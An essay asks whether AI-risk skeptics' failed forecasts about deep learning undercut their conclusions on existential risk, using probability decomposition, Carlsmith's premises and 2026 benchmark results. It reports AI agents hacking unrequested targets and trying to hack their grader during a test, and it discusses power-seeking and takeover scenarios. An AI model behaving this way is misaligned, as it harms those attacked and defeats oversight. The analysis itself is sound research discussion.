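# Whether failed capability forecasts undermine skeptics' conclusions about AI risk

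## The skeptics and the claims behind their view of AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it for decades, and the argument has always had its skeptics: people who think the danger is tiny, or distant, or less important than the ordinary harms AI already does. Several well-known skeptics also forecast that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, would stop improving well short of human ability. (Deep learning trains neural networks, many layers of simple computing units whose connections adjust as the network works through examples.)

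Many of those forecasts have failed. A person can be mistaken about how fast a technology will improve and still be right about whether it will kill everyone, so critics of the skeptics may be wrong when they infer, as they tend to, that people who misjudged what AI could do have misjudged the danger too. How much the failure matters depends on what each skeptic's conclusion rested on.

### The case for existential risk, and four ways to reject it

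Most versions of the case for concern reduce to a chain of four steps:

1. People build very capable AI, able to match or outdo humans at most intellectual work.
2. The AI pursues aims that people did not intend.
3. People fail to correct it.
4. The result is catastrophic: extinction, or a loss of control that humanity cannot reverse.

Each step presupposes the ones above it, so the probability of the whole chain is a product:

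P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1, 2 and 3)

The product of the last three factors is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that people build very capable AI. A skeptic who shows that any one of the four factors is close to zero has shown that the total risk is close to zero. Merely doubting a factor achieves much less, because halving one factor only halves the total, and half of a large risk may still be large.

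Four claims do the work of denying the steps. The example sentences are invented.

| Claim | Content | Step at issue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall claim | Current methods will stop improving well short of human-level ability | 1 | "These models will level off soon, because predicting text was never going to add up to thinking." |
| Goal claim | Intelligence does not bring a drive to seek power or resist people | 2 | "A machine that can design a bridge has no more wish to rule us than the bridge has." |
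| Control claim | People will be able to keep very capable AI doing what they intend | 3 | "Engineers will test these systems the way they test aircraft, and switch off the ones that misbehave." |
| Harm claim | Even a capable system acting against people could not kill or permanently disempower humanity | 4 | "No machine, however hostile, could reach every farm and island on Earth." |

The goal claim corresponds only loosely to step 2. A skeptic can accept that AI systems will often do things nobody intended and still deny that those things would include taking power.

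Only the stall claim is entirely a capability forecast, a prediction about what AI systems will or will not be able to do. It is usually about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then, with further training, to follow instructions. For several years AI companies have improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). People who make the stall claim think scaling can improve LLMs only up to a limit. The other three claims are about what happens if very capable AI does arrive, through scaling or another method.

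The chain describes one route to disaster, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists another, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Here the harmful aim belongs to a human, so the goal claim is no reassurance. The control claim is little reassurance either, since the attacker wants a perfectly obedient system. The stall and harm claims still apply.

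### Who the skeptics are

Skeptics of AI risk come from different intellectual backgrounds. Some of the best-known helped develop deep learning, and others have long criticized it.

Yann LeCun is the most eminent of the skeptics who build AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) described him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. He has long argued that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence but that a different design, which he calls objective-driven AI, could. Such a system would plan its actions to meet set objectives under built-in constraints.

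Andrew Ng is a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, the team that brought deep learning into much of Google's business. He has also taught deep learning to a huge online audience. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

François Chollet falls between the two camps. He wrote Keras, one of the most popular deep learning libraries, yet he argued in 2019 that the field was rewarding skill gained from training data when it should reward the ability to learn something new. To measure that ability, he created ARC, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

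Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is a persistent public critic of deep learning. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* that deep learning was a better ladder, but that a better ladder does not necessarily reach the moon. In the Carnegie Council interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said that LLMs such as GPT-3 were "not actually the right solution" for general intelligence.

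Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, supervised Marcus's doctorate and criticized neural-network models of language in the 1980s. He is better known to the public for his books on human progress, and he set out his doubts about AI catastrophe in one of them, *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies analogy and abstraction in people and machines, and has often warned that impressive test scores can hide a lack of understanding. In a 2023 public debate in Toronto, she and LeCun argued against the proposition that AI research poses an existential threat.

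Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Since 2018 he has published dated predictions about AI and robotics and graded them himself every year, so his record is unusually easy to check.

Oren Etzioni was the first chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that builds language models. In 2016 he polled fellows of the main American society of AI researchers about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Most respondents expected it to take more than 25 years or never happen.

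LeCun and Ng expected neural networks to keep improving, and said so early, when most of the field disagreed. LeCun's pessimism is about one family of networks, LLMs. Marcus and Pinker, and more cautiously Mitchell and Brooks, thought deep learning itself lacked something that minds have. Rapid progress in deep learning therefore counts directly against what these four expected. It counts against LeCun only to the extent that LLMs produced it, and barely counts against Ng, who forecast progress all along.

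### Near zero, too far off, or serious but not fatal

News coverage often gives every skeptic the same opinion. In fact they reach at least three different conclusions.

One claim is that the risk is near zero. LeCun told Forlini that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to recent incidents of AI systems breaking into other organizations' computers, which he blamed on bad design and poor oversight.) Axios reported that when asked for a probability on another occasion, he said any figure was a wild guess but that the event was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he could not rule extinction out categorically but would rank it with aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan has also argued that AI may already have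 reached something like general intelligence, so his confidence does not depend on the stall claim.

Another conclusion is that the risk is too far off to act on. Ng's remark about Mars is an example, since Mars could become overcrowded one day but nobody needs to plan for it now. Etzioni's poll supported the same view. This view depends on when the risk is expected to arrive, and it weakens as that time approaches. People who take the risk seriously have also held versions of it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that calls in 2023 to pause AI had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

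The term "risk dismissal" covers both of these conclusions. It does not cover the view that extinction is unlikely but other harms are serious. Marcus is the clearest example of this view. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but a few months later he declined to sign a one-sentence statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). He held the same position in 2026. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) rejected the idea of extinction by 2030 but insisted that AI was already doing damage. A few weeks later, Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported that Marcus expected the technology to cause deaths and thought the industry's self-regulation inadequate.

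Individual skeptics' views do not fit neatly into categories. Marcus granted that superintelligence would "presumably" come eventually, and denied that machines were trying to take over now or would be soon, so part of his reassurance is about timing and would need to be reassessed later. Pinker calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, which sounds as if he puts the risk near zero, but the subtitle of the piece in which he wrote this includes the words "the dangers of AI are real".

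### The dispute of autumn 2026

Interest in these distinctions spread beyond specialists in September 2026. In July, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Then, in the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported more than 110 million views of Coxon's post that week. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

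The warnings contained little that was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the argument at book length in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had done so again in 2025. The percentages put on the risk don't deserve much weight either. Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, makes the same complaint from the skeptical side. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he describes extinction forecasts as prophecies that depend on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues conceded that they could not rule extinction out. If neither side trusts the overall estimates, the argument has to be about the individual steps behind them.

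On 12 September, the head of a leading AI company called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also pointed to the Hugging Face agents, which had attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, then attempting global coordination.

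Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that frontier AI development needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown, and President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Amodei gave less alarming odds than his staff. He told CNN that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high" and depended on which path the industry and governments took, as NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

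A call to slow down makes skeptics' opinions relevant to policy, and the skeptics came under pressure to defend theirs. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might end in human extinction, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and offered written arguments instead. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he immediately raised Pinker's record. He wrote that at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, Pinker seemed to have found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was.

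That is a fair challenge to the stall claim, but Pinker made other arguments in his letter, including that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He also questioned the track record of people who predict catastrophe. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November, Pinker (2026) observed that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that its forecasters' median dates were somewhat later, and in the passage he quoted, the killing does not begin until mid-2030.

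## What a failed premise does to a conclusion

The case against the skeptics, stated quickly, is an invalid argument: if AI stalls, we are safe; AI did not stall; so we are not safe. Logicians call the mistake denying the antecedent, the antecedent being the "if" part of an "if... then" sentence. A driver would make the same mistake by assuming that a car will start because its tank is full, when the battery may be flat.

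When a premise fails, the conclusion loses only the support that premise gave it, and anyone who wants to keep the conclusion needs another reason for it. Critics can repair the argument by changing "if" to "only if": we are safe only if AI stalls, AI did not stall, so we are not safe. That argument is valid, but the whole dispute is now about the new premise, which claims that nothing except a stall would protect people. Those who think catastrophe is almost certain would accept it. Kaplan, whose confidence never depended on a stall, would not, and we cannot tell from test scores alone which of them is right.

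Skeptics can also make the opposite mistake of claiming that failed forecasts have no bearing on safety. Nearly everybody thinks people are at least slightly safer if AI stalls than if it doesn't, and anyone who thinks so must become less confident of safety on learning that there will be no stall. Suppose a skeptic thinks a stall is 95% likely, and is 99.9% confident of safety if AI stalls and 90% confident if it doesn't. Her overall confidence is the weighted average, about 99.4%, and it falls to 90% once she learns there will be no stall. If she had been 99.8% confident of safety even without a stall, the same news would have barely changed her confidence. The failed forecast therefore leaves her with her estimate for a world of very capable AI, which she may have considered carefully or never thought about much.

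### Linked premises and separate reasons

How much a skeptic loses when a premise fails also depends on how the premises fit together. Theorists of argument distinguish linked premises from convergent ones. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2006) describes the intuition that linked premises together form a single reason for a conclusion, while convergent premises are separate reasons for it. *Argument Structure And Disciplinary Perspective* (1998) explains that a linked premise is incomplete alone and that removing it leaves a gap.

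In a linked argument, the premises support the conclusion only when taken together. For example, the last bus leaves at eleven and the concert ends at half past eleven, so we can't take the bus home. If the concert ends at ten instead, the bus timetable gives us no reason to find another way home. In a convergent argument, each premise supports the conclusion separately. For example, a leaking roof and a motorway behind the garden are both reasons not to buy a house. If the house gets a new roof, the motorway is still a reason not to buy it.

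A skeptic who makes both the stall claim and the harm claim has two independent reasons for the conclusion, provided that the doubts about AI's power to destroy humanity do not depend on AI being weak. If the stall claim fails, the other reason still stands, although the skeptic ought to be less certain of the conclusion. Another skeptic might argue that human-level AI is a century away and that engineers will have learned to control it by then. The second claim depends on the first, so if human-level AI arrives in ten years, this skeptic loses both reasons.

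Ng's comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars is also a linked argument. If advanced AI is not far off, the argument fails, because it makes no claim about what happens when that AI arrives.

The distinction is harder to apply than these examples suggest. *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction* questions whether the intuition captures a real difference. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, describe how scholars try to draw the line by revising a premise and seeing how the argument's strength changes, and their subtitle calls the problem unsolved. Yu (2025) notes in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure* that it can be ambiguous whether premises work separately or jointly.

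If a skeptic is available to answer questions, a cruder test is to ask what they would think of the risk if LLMs matched the best human researchers two years from now. A skeptic with a separate reason for their conclusion can state it, while one who can only answer that this won't happen has been relying on the claim that progress will stall.

### Two skeptics and one formula

The four-step product shortens to a formula with two factors:

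risk = P(very capable AI) × conditional risk

Take two invented skeptics, Ruth and Tom. Both think there is a 5% chance that anyone will build very capable AI in their lifetimes. Ruth thinks that such AI, if it came, would carry a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. Tom thinks the chance would be 1%. Then progress surprises them, and both raise their 5% to 80%. (They stop short of 100% because systems that beat this year's forecasts could still level off later.)

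| | Conditional risk | Total risk at 5% | Total risk at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20% | 1% | 16% |
| Tom | 1% | 0.05% | 0.8% |

Both totals rise 16-fold, because 80 is 16 times 5 and nothing else has changed. Only Tom can still call the risk small. He should expect things to go well, but 0.8% is 1 chance in 125, which makes it hard to defend the claim that the subject deserves no attention. Ruth now holds a view close to Hinton's, though she has changed her mind only about how fast the technology would improve.

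Before the surprise, Ruth and Tom would both have called extinction very unlikely. An overall estimate does not show how much of that confidence comes from doubting the technology and how much from expecting things to go well after it arrives. The conditional risk is also an upper limit on the overall estimate, so however badly Tom misjudged the pace of AI, correcting that mistake alone cannot raise his estimate above 1%.

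The formula contains a simplification, which is that the risk is zero unless someone builds very capable AI. This isn't quite true, since a weaker system might help an attacker design a pathogen. The fuller version adds a second term:

risk = P(capable) × risk if capable + P(not capable) × risk if not capable

Suppose both skeptics put the risk from weaker AI at 0.1%. This barely affects Ruth's estimate, which still rises from about 1.1% to 16%. Tom's rises from about 0.15% to 0.82%, less than sixfold, because most of the small risk he saw at the start came from weaker AI. The short formula therefore exaggerates the proportional change for people whose conditional risk is tiny, but is close enough for everyone else.

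### Carlsmith's six premises

Ruth and Tom were extremely doubtful about the technology at first. Further proof that very capable AI is coming changes much less for somebody who already thought it likely. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through a real example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke the worry into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

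Carlsmith's premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He uses "misaligned" narrowly, to describe a system that would seek power in ways nobody intended because of problems with its objectives.

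In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about the same premises. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). The table shows both sets of answers.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
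| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
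| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. If the first premise were certain, as though such systems already existed, and the rest stayed the same, the product would rise to 7.9%. Someone who thinks the second premise is settled too, given how many companies now sell AI agents, gets just under 10%. By contrast, doubling the 40% on premise 3 or premise 5 doubles the total without any news about capabilities. Ruth's estimate could rise 16-fold because she had thought the technology very unlikely, while Carlsmith's could rise by only about half because he already thought it would probably arrive.

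Those figures are rough, and Carlsmith called them unstable. When he used his lowest and highest plausible values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so a move from 5% to 8% is small compared with his other uncertainties. If such systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2060, there are also three more decades before the 2070 cutoff for something to go wrong, so the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 should probably rise along with that of the first.

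Carlsmith discussed how multiplying a string of probabilities can produce too low an estimate. People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, and they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he reworked the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

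He also treated the total as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. So refuting one of the six premises does not show that people are safe, and a skeptic who infers that it does is also denying the antecedent.

The superforecasters thought the technology was more likely than Carlsmith did, and that aligning it would be harder, yet their overall probability of catastrophe was a fifth of his. Nearly all the disagreement is about the premises after the third. If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's estimates for the remaining premises give about a 25% chance of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' give 0.5%.

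Part of that gap is about values, because Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics. The forecasters' answers are also inconsistent, since they multiply to about 0.2%, not the 1% they gave for the whole argument. Even so, the forecasters clearly expected very capable AI and still thought disaster improbable. Evidence that the technology was coming would have added little to what they already believed.

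### How Carlsmith's own number moved

In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10%, and the reason he later gave had little to do with faster progress. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he explained that he had noticed what his original figures implied. A 5% total and a 65% chance of getting such systems meant a conditional risk of only about 8%. If he saw machines that outdid humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he would have to feel roughly 92% sure that everything would be fine, and he did not expect to feel that way. If the 65% stayed the same, a total above 10% means a conditional risk above 15%.

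This evidence is odd because the change was in Carlsmith's prediction of his own future fear. He granted that it was a judgment call. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they are on the plane, but they should not raise it in advance. Carlsmith decided that in this case his later self would be the better judge, having seen more, but a skeptic could reasonably decide the opposite.

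By November 2025, Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic were building had a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He gave no date by which this might happen, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the estimates for 2070.

*Predictable updating about AI risk* also gives a limit on how far people can expect their own estimates to move. If a person's probabilities are consistent, they should never think there is more than a 1 in 2 chance that their estimate of something will later double, or more than a 1 in 10 chance that it will rise tenfold. Ruth should therefore have thought beforehand that her 16-fold jump was at most about 6% likely. That fits someone who was astonished by progress in AI, but not a skeptic who says that the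 progress was on trend and that their estimate of the risk rose 16-fold because of it. Either that skeptic's original estimate of the conditional risk was too low, or some other news has changed it.

The rule constrains very small estimates most. Carlsmith gives the example of 0.00002%, or one in five million, which he attributes to the philosopher David Thorstad. Anyone who holds that estimate has to be at least 99.99% sure of never meeting evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad has since called even 0.00002% too generous and doubts that putting numbers on AI risk makes sense. Forecasts about technology rarely deserve that much confidence, so a skeptic with such a low estimate needs extremely strong reasons to think that very capable AI would be safe.

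A rising estimate doesn't show that the skeptic was wrong. Suppose Tom is right that very capable AI carries only a 1% risk. His estimate must still rise when such AI looks likely, and it will fall again only after people have lived with the AI safely for some time. Similarly, a hiker who thinks a river is probably safe to cross will worry more at the bank than in the car park, and less once she is across.

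### When the conditional risk moves too

So far, the conditional risk has stayed fixed while the chance of very capable AI rose. In practice, the same news can change both.

Faster AI progress than expected can raise the conditional risk because it gives people less time to learn from failures in weaker systems. Carlsmith expected failures to grow more severe over time, with AI systems stealing money, for example, before any could seize infrastructure. He thought each failure might provoke product recalls, new laws or even international agreements. Very rapid improvement would leave less time for these responses, especially if AI did much of the work of building its successors. It would also make a short head start more valuable to a company or a misaligned system.

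But capable systems might turn out to obey. Carlsmith put only 40% on his third premise partly because he could imagine the problem proving easier than it looked. Training that penalizes every visible attempt to seek power might solve much of the problem, and ordinary testing should catch many failures before release. Success with today's systems would then be a reason to lower the estimate of conditional risk, but not a decisive one, because a system with long-term aims could behave well for years and change course once it had a realistic chance of achieving them.

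To gauge these effects, suppose lost time doubles the conditional risk, or obedience cuts it to a quarter, and both skeptics still put the chance of very capable AI at 80%.

| | Conditional risk unchanged | Less time to correct failures | Capable systems obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 16% | 32% | 4% |
| Tom | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Even with the good news, both of their risk estimates remain above their starting values of 1% and 0.05%. If the probability rises from 5% to 80%, the conditional risk has to fall 16-fold to keep the total unchanged. For Ruth, that means a fall from 20% to 1.25%. A skeptic can argue that recent progress has been reassuring as well as fast, but it needs to have been very reassuring to offset how much closer the capability now is.

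Doubling Tom's conditional risk may not be enough. If he based his 1% on engineers having fifty years to practice, that argument fails without those years, and his conditional risk might rise to 10%. His total would then be 8%, which is 160 times his original figure. This is the same linked argument as the one about the century. Tom kept his low number through the first surprise only because the formula treated his confidence in control as independent of the date.

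Fast progress could also help safety research. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote that safety might depend on luck, meaning that controlling superintelligent systems turns out not to require major scientific advances soon. Without luck, he thought the best hope was for AI systems short of superintelligence to do much of the necessary research. More capable assistants could do more of it, but people would have little experience working with them, a drawback of fast progress that he had described in 2021.

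A skeptic may also have estimated the conditional risk for the wrong kind of system. That risk is an average over the different ways very capable AI might arrive. Someone in LeCun's position, who expects it to come from objective-driven AI, has in effect estimated how dangerous that kind of system would be. If LLMs get there first, the estimate doesn't apply, and the skeptic needs a new one, which might be higher or lower.

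### Which belief was wrong

All of these calculations assume that a failed forecast should raise the estimated chance of very capable AI. It usually should, but by how much is less obvious because a hypothesis makes predictions only together with background assumptions. When a prediction fails, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

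Take an invented forecast, that no LLM will solve a certain set of puzzles within five years. A skeptic might have reached it from three beliefs:

- Networks that learn from text pick up surface patterns and cannot reason.
- Nobody can solve the puzzles without reasoning.
- Companies will go on training LLMs in roughly the way they do now.

Then an LLM solves the puzzles. If the skeptic was wrong about networks, the stall claim is in serious trouble. If the skeptic was wrong about the puzzles, they were a poor test, and the skeptic can keep the stall claim with some embarrassment. If the companies changed their methods, the skeptic may have been right that the old ones would reach their limits. That is a fair point about the history of the technology, but it isn't reassuring about the risk, which depends on what the systems can do, not on how they were built.

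Logic alone doesn't determine which belief the skeptic should give up, but probability offers some guidance. Suppose the skeptic was 90% sure of the belief about networks, 70% sure about the puzzles and 60% sure that training methods would not change. Suppose also that the three beliefs are independent and that the forecast fails whenever any of them is false. After one failure, confidence in them should fall to about 84%, 52% and 36%. Confidence falls most in the assumptions that were least certain to begin with, so a skeptic can reasonably keep the central belief after one failed forecast.

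Any one failed forecast could be the fault of a bad test or a change of method, but with each further failure it becomes less likely that bad luck with the side assumptions explains them all. If the same skeptic makes a second forecast from the same belief about networks, with new side assumptions of the same quality, and it fails too, confidence in the central belief drops to 75%. After three failures it is 64%, and after four about 50%.

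How much a failed forecast weakens a skeptic's other claims depends on whether they rest on the same central belief. Someone who thinks that neural networks only imitate their training text may infer both that their progress will stall and that they can have no aims of their own. Evidence against the first claim then weakens the second, even if the skeptic never made a forecast about aims, because both rest on the same idea about what networks are. Another skeptic may have based the claim about aims on something else, such as a theory of how evolution gave animals their drives, and four failed forecasts about puzzles don't weaken that theory.

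## Claims that deep learning would stall, and the conclusions that rested on them

Like the invented skeptic with the puzzles, several of AI's best-known skeptics have made forecasts since 2014 that people still quote against them. Some of these forecasts are easier to refute than others. One success refutes a claim that LLMs will never do some task. A claim that progress will flatten is harder to refute, because progress that has continued for years can still stall next year. Nobody can settle a claim that a method can't reach human level, or that human-level AI is decades away, until someone builds such a system or the decades pass.

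| Kind of forecast | Example | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A task LLMs would never do | LeCun, 2022: they would never learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Failed |
| A trend that would flatten | Marcus, 2022: deep learning might already be near diminishing returns | Failed so far, though a narrower version held |
| A method that cannot reach human level | LeCun, 2026: LLMs are not a viable path | Open, but looking weaker |
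| A distance in time | Brooks, 2014: no malevolent AI for a few hundred years | Open |

### Tasks that LLMs would never do

LeCun made the most famous of these forecasts on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He argued that when someone pushes a table, the objects on it move too, and that this is so obvious nobody writes it down. Even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text, he said, was "never gonna learn about this". OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, noted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such reasoning with ease.

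A defender of LeCun could point out that GPT-4 accepts images as well as text, so it may have learned about tables from pictures. LeCun had long argued that machines should learn from images and video, so adding pictures was partly what he had advised. That defends the forecast as literally worded. But people took it as a claim about what the GPT series could never do, and that claim proved wrong almost at once.

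The arithmetic puzzles of 2022 have a similar history. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave wrong answers when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. He, Pinker and several others argued by email about whether bigger models would stop making such mistakes. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalled that Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were generally more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

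Alexander writes in his open letter to Pinker that he had predicted GPT-4 and GPT-5 would stop making these mistakes, that Pinker had guessed they wouldn't, and that GPT-4 could add two and one "just fine". Pinker's new example in 2023 was that chatbots couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, but that is no longer a useful test either.

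The skeptics found real errors, but they were wrong to blame the errors on the method, which would have meant that every larger model shared them. One model's errors are poor evidence about the next model.

### A trend that would flatten

In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He argued that scaling laws, the regular decline in a model's errors as companies scale it up, are only observations and might not hold forever. He added that models even larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In a 2023 remark reproduced in Alexander's letter, Pinker wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

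Marcus was right that no law guarantees progress, but his suggestion about timing now looks wrong. The research group Epoch AI runs a math test called FrontierMath, using problems it commissions from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and went on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many of the problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43, but the corrections can't account for most of the gap.

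A skeptic might also suspect leaks, since OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Unsolved problems are better evidence, because nobody has an answer to leak. In October, Zvi reported in his newsletter *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of about three hours of heavy computing per problem. OpenAI said that results it had not put into computer-checkable form could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). But if even half of the solutions are right, "diminishing returns" is a poor description of the four years since Marcus's article.

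Pinker's sentence is harder to judge, because whether growth is exponential depends on what one measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number and which Alexander puts forward as a sort of IQ for AI, has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year, which is linear growth. The testing organization METR estimates how long a task can be, in skilled human working time, before a model fails at it more than half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is exponential growth. (METR later cut its values for recent models by up to 20%, and it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.) Pinker's remark is therefore true on Epoch's index but false on METR's measure. If he meant that progress would be modest, as most readers would assume, he was wrong.

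One narrower forecast did hold, that making LLMs bigger would not be enough to solve Chollet's first ARC puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, Chollet reported that LLMs had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although companies had enormously increased the scale of their models in those years. Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for success. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," Chollet wrote. Someone who made the narrower forecast in 2022 would have been right, but if they had also inferred that AI companies would not do well on ARC, they would have been wrong by the end of 2024.

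### A method that cannot reach human level

In September 2026, LeCun was still calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* in the French magazine Alliancy. This is his main claim about them, and it has never depended on any single puzzle. Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as human-level, so the claim can't yet be shown false, but it can become less plausible.

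The most relevant evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles. It puts the solver in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the solver must work out the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Astra then scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory.

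The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence. That score leaves a gap of about 37 points on a test that people pass, which is a reason to keep LeCun's claim open. But the designers built the test around what AI systems were bad at, and six months earlier the gap was above 99 points.

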